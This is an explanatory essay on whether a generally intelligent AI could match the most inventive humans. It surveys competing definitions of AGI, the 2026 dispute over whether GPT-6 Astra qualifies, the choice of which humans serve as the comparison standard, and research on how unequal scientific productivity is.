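# Could a Generally Intelligent AI Match the Most Inventive Humans? Inventiveness, General Capability and the Single Scale of Intelligence

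## The question and the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all kinds of mental work. Whether such a system would also match the most inventive people is a separate question. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, posed a well-known version of it in January 2025. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AI could play the board game Go at world-champion level, and then asked, "But could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information that Einstein had. He thought the systems of the day were still a long way from that.

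DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for any computer to try, so AlphaGo learned which moves are plausible and searched only among those. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis names three features that make a problem suit this kind of method: a huge space of possible combinations, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise. Playing Go has all three, but inventing Go lacks at least the objective, since nobody has a formula for the elegance of a game, and the inventor has to settle the board and the rules before anybody can win. Hassabis makes the same distinction in science between proving someone else's conjecture and making one worth proving, and he told Manyika that "asking the right question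 is the hardest part of science."

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Within a week a colleague told the researcher Olle Häggström that AI still lacked real creativity, because no AI had ever thought up a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. His stronger reply is that an open problem gains prestige over years, as mathematicians try it and fail. The best models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than one year, so even a very good conjecture from an AI could not yet have the standing of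 the Riemann hypothesis.

That reply rebuts the colleague's evidence, but it gives no positive reason to think AI can pose such questions. The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker, at least against Hassabis, because he had asked for new conjectures and "not just" proofs of existing ones almost two years before the proof appeared.

The question about Go combines several disagreements. People differ over what general capability is, particularly over whether a system must already do many things or only be able to learn them. They also differ over whom to compare it with. Most adults have never invented a game that anyone else wanted to play, so an AI that matched the typical adult at everything might never invent one either, whereas an AI that matched the best person at every task would have to. "Inventive" also needs a definition that requires more than novelty, because a program that combines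 rules at random can produce a new game in a second, but the game will almost certainly be bad. A workable definition is the capacity to produce things or ideas that are new, valuable and not obvious to those who already know the field.

The question is whether a system could be generally capable without being inventive. The answer matters for forecasting because many forecasts place AI systems on a single scale of intelligence and infer from a system's position how it will affect science and the economy. If a system can be generally capable without being inventive, that inference may fail for the effects people care about most.

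### How current systems work

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating.

Developers first train such a model by running an enormous collection of writing through the network, which predicts the next piece of text at each point. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. Over a vast number of such adjustments, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of them help with prediction.

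The next stage is called post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that tests whether code runs. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises.

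The two stages affect inventiveness differently, because prediction rewards a model for resembling what people have already written, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, even if no person has ever done it. AlphaGo, which also learned partly by reinforcement learning, played a move far outside human strategy as move 37 of one game against Lee Sedol, and it helped AlphaGo win. But reinforcement learning needs a grader, which is the same problem that came up with inventing Go.

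An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it issue commands, for example to search the web, edit a file or run a program. The software passes each result back to the model as new text, and the model then chooses its next command. This loop continues until the model stops or someone stops it. Developers can also set many agents to work on parts of the same problem.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They have used the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, as a benchmark. The people who build a benchmark usually know the right answers in advance, which makes scoring easy but also makes a high score better evidence of mastery than of invention.

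Mathematics has a stricter kind of check. An ordinary proof is an argument in prose, and other mathematicians judge whether it holds. A human or machine writes a formal proof in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. If a single step fails, Lean rejects the proof, regardless of its length or its author's reputation. The first Lean version of the Riemann proof was roughly 17 million lines long, which no referee could read, but the kernel could still check it.

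Lean can verify that a proof supports its formal statement, however, but not that the statement says what mathematicians meant. VentureBeat reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others confirmed that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matched the vetted version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. For another proof that it released the same week, Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the statement matched the intended meaning. Lean also cannot measure whether a theorem is interesting. Developers can use it to grade proofs, but nobody has an equally dependable way to grade conjectures.

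These systems have improved so fast that a 2025 description of them is badly out of date in December 2026. In 2025 the notable result in mathematics was a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. In November 2026, besides the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations. Programming has advanced just as quickly. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), estimated in February that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a lower standard than "reliably". The same report called performance "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting objects.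 People also still do an important part of the work. VentureBeat describes human researchers as setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and making sense of the results. That is close to the part Hassabis asked about, though AI might be able to do more of it than people have so far handed over.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to AGI

The idea that a generally intelligent machine would also invent things is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would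 leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument depends heavily on the words "all" and "however clever". Good's machine outdoes the best human designers because the definition requires it to, so its inventiveness is an assumption. The argument does not apply to a machine that only equals ordinary people at everything, which might design nothing better than what its makers already had. Good himself thought people started out more imaginative than machines, which he credited with speed and accuracy in routine calculation. His engineering prediction was more accurate than most. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the networks behind today's language models.

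For decades afterwards, each machine that beat people did so at only one thing. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had no other notable ability. Until then, people had treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but they promptly stopped, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people habitually dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine has it.

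Researchers call systems of this kind narrow AI. AlphaGo is another example, and so is DeepMind's AlphaFold. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than any human scientist. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, but it solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology, and Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. So a system can be superhuman at a task, and can contribute to discovery, without being general.

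The opposite of narrow AI is "artificial general intelligence", a term that appeared in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper warned that "advanced artificial general intelligence" was among the new technologies that could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud, a physicist, meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace people in almost any part of industrial or military work. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. This standard is lower than Good's, since most of the people such a system would replace are not inventors. Gubrud still expected these systems to invent. They could work as engineers on their own improvement, and because they would not tire and their owners could copy them at will,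 he thought that "merely to reproduce human intelligence" would probably be to surpass it.

Hardly anyone took up the term from Gubrud. It spread in the 2000s after other people arrived at it independently, as Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

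The alternative was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that programs such as Deep Blue were "weak", and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. One attraction of the new term was its echo of the "g factor", the general factor of intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The name therefore suggested that intelligence in machines, as perhaps in people, is largely one quantity. Goertzel was wary of the word "general", and noted that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

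The term AGI still has no settled meaning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model qualified as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). His remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) are more guarded. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and found it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. In October, after Astra's release, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. For AGI, he requires a system to show the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's.

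## What "artificial general intelligence" means

Brockman and Hassabis disagreed in the autumn of 2026 about whether AGI had arrived, but they were using different definitions. Every definition of AGI must specify which tasks count, and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by these two choices. The tasks that count can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do.

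If general intelligence meant already having every human skill, no person would be generally intelligent. A surgeon, for example, usually cannot fly a plane or read Sanskrit. If it means being able to learn such skills, the surgeon is a much better candidate, since the same person could have trained as a pilot. Current AI models tend to be the opposite. They finish training with far more skills than any one person, but they are poor at learning new ones afterwards.

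In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of generality also needs a standard of performance and a budget of computing, memory, time and tools. Majumdar formally defines a system's generality as its average performance, within that budget, on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. Without these details, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false. This is a fair point about logic, but people communicate well enough with many words, such as "educated", that nobody could define this precisely.

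### How six definitions make the two choices

The most ambitious definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment that returns an observation and a reward after every action, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight,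 so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

The definition covers every computable environment, and its formula does not refer to people. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to learn, but the score counts only the reward. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore class this as a definition about doing. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

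An agent could get a very high Υ without inventing anything. Every environment comes with a reward, so the agent always has an objective, which the inventor of Go lacked. Some environment in E does reward the agent for designing a game that people love. But any program that simulates human taste must be enormous, so that environment has almost no weight, and only a perfect score would require success in it.

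François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet's measure, "skill-acquisition efficiency", accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its amount of practice, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests based on this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

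Taken literally, that includes inventing, if inventing is a skill that somebody has acquired. The test itself, ARC-AGI-3, is narrower. It puts the player into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It also made up an algebraic shorthand to keep track of the games, and in one setup it wrote small software libraries for them. The shorthand and libraries are new and useful, but probably wouldn't surprise a programmer. The games' designers had fixed the goal of every level in advance, and ARC Prize now lists "open-ended innovation" among things a future test might measure.

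OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by what it does, and covers only tasks that people pay for. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money, but on any of these readings an AI could meet the standard without inventing anything, because inventing is a small part of paid work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a cruder standard, an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to this kind of standard because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

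*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels instead of a single threshold. It rates breadth and performance separately, so a chess computer can be very strong but narrow, and an early language model broad but weak. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* The tasks include planning, judging one's own work and learning from experience. The median skilled adult has rarely invented much, so a competent AGI need not be very inventive. A superintelligence must outdo the best inventors if inventing is one of the tasks.

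Hassabis's definition is the most demanding of those that refer to people. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him asking for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". He includes Einstein's abilities in this, so his definition requires an AGI to be inventive, much as Good's required an ultraintelligent machine to be.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI, which must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test abilities that such adults commonly have and deliberately leave out their combined expertise. The tests closest to invention are exercises in producing ideas quickly, such as listing uses for a pencil or ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. Fluency exercises as a whole make up 6% of the total score. They use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all of AI research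 and development without human help, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

| Definition | Which tasks | Do or learn | Must the system invent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Anything computable, with more weight on simple environments | Do, though this takes learning | Only for a perfect score |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | Learn | By the wording, yes; in the current test, no |
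| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Do | No |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Do, with learning as one of the tasks | Only at the top |
| Hassabis | Nearly any human cognitive task | Do | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Abilities common among well-educated adults | Do, with learning as one domain | No |

### Putting a number on it

Hendrycks and colleagues are unusual in offering a score, on which 100% means AGI. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on over a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. They take ten domains from the theory, give each 10% of the total score, and test AI systems with adapted versions of the kinds of task psychologists give people.

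| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

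GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something in one session and still know it days later. Developers freeze a model's weights when training ends, so nothing it processes afterwards changes them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to give the model a great deal of text at once. This can substitute for memory within a session, but it becomes impractical over weeks or months. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but thought memory needed a breakthrough.

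Because the total is calculated by adding up the domain scores, a system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend reporting the score for each domain as well as the total.

Other ways of combining the scores give a much lower result when one score is very low. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero if any score is zero, and so is the minimum. If the system's memory improved from 0% to 10% of the human standard, the ordinary average would rise from 90% to 91%, the geometric mean from 0% to 79%, and the minimum from 0% to 10%.

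*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the published scores in this way, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The geometric mean was 16%, but only because Fourati replaced the zero for memory with one-millionth of full marks. Keeping the zero would give a mean of zero, and a floor of 1% would give about 39%, so the 16% mostly reflects the choice of floor. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of rules, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, which is stricter than the geometric mean. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test. This is weak support for the measure, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

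The right rule depends partly on an empirical question, which is whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It reached 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. Engineers could therefore make up for this weakness without changing the model, at least for the length of a game, but nobody has shown that they can do so for a job that lasts a year.

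The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though a total for a 2026 model would be more useful. Before Astra's release, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, run as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but below 100%. In an October 2025 essay with Hiscott, Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

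### Whether human intelligence is general

The definitions that refer to people all assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for many years at Meta, thinks this is false. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Goldfeder, LeCun and their other co-authors set out the argument in full.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with evolution, which shaped people to be good at whatever helped them survive. People find walking over rough ground easy and chess hard, but the reverse is true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. People mistake their own specialities for the whole range of possible tasks because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet it is not particularly difficult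 to write a program that plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that all methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, consider guessing the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. Of all possible strings that begin in a given way, exactly half continue with a zero, so no rule can be right more than half the time on average. A rule that does well on orderly strings must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one.

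They conclude that existing definitions fail in one of three ways. A definition that covers every computable task is not feasible. One that covers only human tasks is inconsistent, because it calls something general when it is not. A definition whose list of tasks keeps growing is impossible to assess.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every possible environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis calls a system generally intelligent if its design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both approximate this, and compares them to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory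 that can carry out any computation. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. On chess, he found it remarkable that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, it can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems because its memory, time and attention are finite.

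They are right about this. Hassabis's theoretical point also applies to a home computer from the 1980s, which could run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory, but which nobody would call generally intelligent. A useful notion of generality has to describe what a system can learn with the resources it actually has.

The No Free Lunch theorem, however, is a much weaker objection to AGI. It gives equal weight to all possible problems, nearly all of which are patternless noise that nobody will ever want to solve. The real world has regularities, and a system that exploits them can beat people at every task they care about without violating the theorem. The argument about dividing energy among infinitely many tasks has the same limitation, because the number of human tasks is finite. Both arguments do imply that a specialist will often beat a generalist with the same resources,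 but a generalist can be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still be better at it than any person.

In ordinary usage, "general" can describe a range that is wide but not unlimited. A general hospital, for example, treats only people. The remaining complaint, that "general" is the wrong word for such a range of abilities, is therefore stricter than ordinary usage. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name matters because it determines what researchers aim for, and that copying humans is too limited an aim.

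Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. This definition is based on learning and is broader than most definitions of AGI. They propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which they regard as much easier to assess than an endless list of skills. But they don't specify what makes a task useful, and someone still has to choose the tasks for the test. If inventing is a task that humans can do, SAI has to be able to learn it. Measuring how quickly it learns to invent would be difficult, because nobody can say in advance when an invention is finished.

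They also expect the best systems to be specialists, so that one AI would predict protein structures and another would fold laundry. The Riemann proof counts somewhat against this, because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write code and answer questions. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate such cases by suggesting that broad models do well because different parts of them specialise. That may be true, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against their view.

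Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is his best argument, since it rests on something people have actually done. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for aeronautics, so people must be able to adapt well beyond the tasks that shaped them. A sceptic could answer that nobody built a 747 alone, and that this adaptability belongs to a civilisation with libraries and factories rather than to any one person. Either way, the programs that beat Carlsen were playing a game that people invented. If people deserve to be called general mainly because they invent things, a machine that could do every routine task but invent nothing would lack the ability that best justifies calling it general.

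### Whether AGI already exists

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by the same distinction, is narrow despite its superhuman ability.

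Astra's release turned this into a public argument. Three days after Brockman's remarks, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. His post also mentioned how many Nvidia systems had trained Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

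A declaration of AGI by OpenAI would once have had financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that it had reached AGI, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). In April 2026 the companies replaced this condition with fixed end dates of 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

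OpenAI's own definition is hard for Astra to meet. The same Huxiu article reports that Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate, and most employers would want better than 80%. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Neither figure measures the share of paid work that Astra could do better than people, but they make it doubtful that the share is "most".

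Forrester, a consultancy, declared that AGI was here, citing a definition it had published in August 2025. The definition requires software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester found Astra strong at building tools but only just adequate at learning, because it loses what it learns when the session ends. However, the verdict relies on Forrester's first stage of AGI, which requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, an odd standard for general intelligence.

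A few months before Astra, Todd checked four prominent definitions and concluded that no model met any of them. On Morris and colleagues' levels, models had reached "emerging" but not "competent". Some of the weaknesses he listed, such as trouble with projects longer than a couple of days, may already be out of date, but his reason for keeping the standard high still applies. An AI that can do almost everything people do works more like an addition to the labour force than a tool, and could speed up science and economic growth dramatically. If people use "AGI" for less capable AI that is still a tool, they may be unprepared for AI that can do almost everything they do.

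Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Agüera y Arcas judges by breadth, while Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. They could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Even under a single definition, the answer can depend on what one counts. Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer actions than people did, but Chollet's measure also takes account of prior knowledge and experience, and Astra's training had given it far more of both than any human tester had. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

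Even with a shared definition, people could still disagree about whether learning over months requires a new kind of model or only better software around the model. They could also disagree about whether one system has all the abilities in question. For example, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society notes that abilities spread over several systems do not show that any one of them is general.

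The disagreement about invention is also partly factual. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is one user's impression, and he has worked on AI for decades, so many other people would find that Astra does a great deal they could not. Goertzel considers the missing spark a reason not to call Astra AGI, as Hassabis would, but a system could meet the definitions of OpenAI and of Hendrycks and colleagues without it.

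## Which humans an AI is compared with

Goertzel compared Astra with himself, an experienced AI researcher. Other people compare AI with a typical adult or with Einstein, and they use the term "human-level" for all these comparisons. At least five standards are in use, and a system can meet some of them but not others.

The lowest standard is the median adult, who is better at a task than half of all adults. The website *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* defines AGI as a machine that performs at this level. This standard gives odd results for skills most people never learn. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, as *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* points out, but we would still expect an AGI to play a reasonable game.

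For such skills, a trained expert is a more natural comparison. In the countdown, "superintelligence" means a machine that reaches expert level in practically any field. On Google DeepMind's levels, an AI that outperforms 90% of skilled adults is only an "expert" AGI, so the same machine could be a superintelligence on one scale and an AGI on the other.

The best living person in each field is a much higher standard, because that person differs from field to field. No single human meets it, so the researchers whose argument Johnson reports think AGI should not require universal mastery. If the standard is the best person in history, an AI also has to match Newton and Einstein. The essay *Analogy, Grossman, Intelligence* describes a shift toward this standard. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that a model that worked out quantum gravity might count as AGI. The essay objects that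 the "extreme tail" of human ability is the most demanding definition possible.

Humanity working together is an even more demanding standard, at least in some fields. In chess, extra people add little. In 1999, Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* claims that DeepMind's program AlphaZero could easily beat all of humanity combined, though nobody has tested this. Extra people add more in science, because researchers divide up the work and build on each other's results over centuries.

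How well AI compares with humans at proving theorems depends heavily on which humans are the standard. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

| Compared with | The 2025 models at proving theorems |
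|---|---|
| The median adult | Far better, since most adults could not solve any of the six problems |
| A trained expert | Better than most contestants, but well short of a research mathematician |
| The best living person | Worse, since some students solved all six |
| The best person in history | Much worse, since people like Gauss proved theorems that opened up new fields |
| Humanity working together | Worse, since people had written and solved all six problems beforehand |

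Comparisons with trained experts give mixed results because contests differ from research. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, whereas high-quality research takes months or years. The models also failed the sixth IMO problem, the one most relevant to inventiveness. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes it as requiring creativity and abstraction.

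Sixteen months later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had managed in 167 years. On that theorem they did better than all of humanity had, though they could draw on everything earlier mathematicians had published. But Claude had a human partner, and a single theorem is not enough to compare Claude with the best mathematicians across their whole field.

### How unequal inventive output is

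In most research fields, a few people produce far more than the rest. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how often each author appeared in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916, crediting only the senior author of a joint paper, as *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) recounts. The number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers:

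A(n) = A(1) / n²

Here A(n) is the number of authors who wrote exactly n papers. If 1,000 people write one paper, about 250 write two, 111 write three and 10 write ten. Only one person writes 31. If nobody writes more than that, the authors with at least ten papers are about 5% of authors but write about 30% of the papers.

Other fields do not follow the formula exactly. In concussion research, *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) counted 16,658 authors with one paper, 3,397 with two and 1,350 with three. Lotka's law predicts about 4,160 with two and 1,850 with three. The paper calls the law a good fit, but an exponent of about 2.3 matches these three counts better than 2. With a higher exponent, very prolific authors are rarer and write a smaller share of the papers.

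Paper counts are a poor measure of inventiveness, because most papers contain little that would surprise a specialist. Highly inventive work is probably even rarer than Lotka's law implies. In *Scientific Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argues that an idea's creativity is the product of several qualities rather than their sum, so an idea that lacks any one of them scores zero. On this account, most ideas score near zero and a few score far higher.

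The physicist William Shockley made a similar argument about people in 1957. He found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Shockley suggested that writing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight abilities would be about 25 times as productive (1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 25.6). So people with fairly similar abilities can have very different output.

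Simonton also proposed the equal-odds rule. As *Not Quite Equal Odds* states it, the number of successful ideas a person has is proportional to the number they produce. If one work in fifty succeeds, a composer who writes 50 pieces can expect one success, and a composer who writes 500 can expect ten, along with ten times as many failures. If everyone had the same odds, the most inventive people would be the most prolific. An AI whose ideas were as good as an average scientist's could then match them by producing more ideas, as long as someone could pick out the good ones.

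But people do not all seem to have the same odds. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) tested the assumption that every work in a field is equally likely to be a hit. It reshuffled real careers 100 times to create artificial ones that fit this assumption, then compared the biggest hits in both. They did not match in artistic fields, and earlier research had found the same for scientists. The paper also considers a model in which each person has a constant factor, Q, that raises or lowers the success of everything they make. However, Q might not be pure ability, because a famous director's next film will get a large audience even if it is mediocre.

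The rule fits the evidence better within a single career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that each of a person's three biggest hits is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their works. But these hits tend to come close together, so a person's odds of producing one seem to improve for a while and then fall back.

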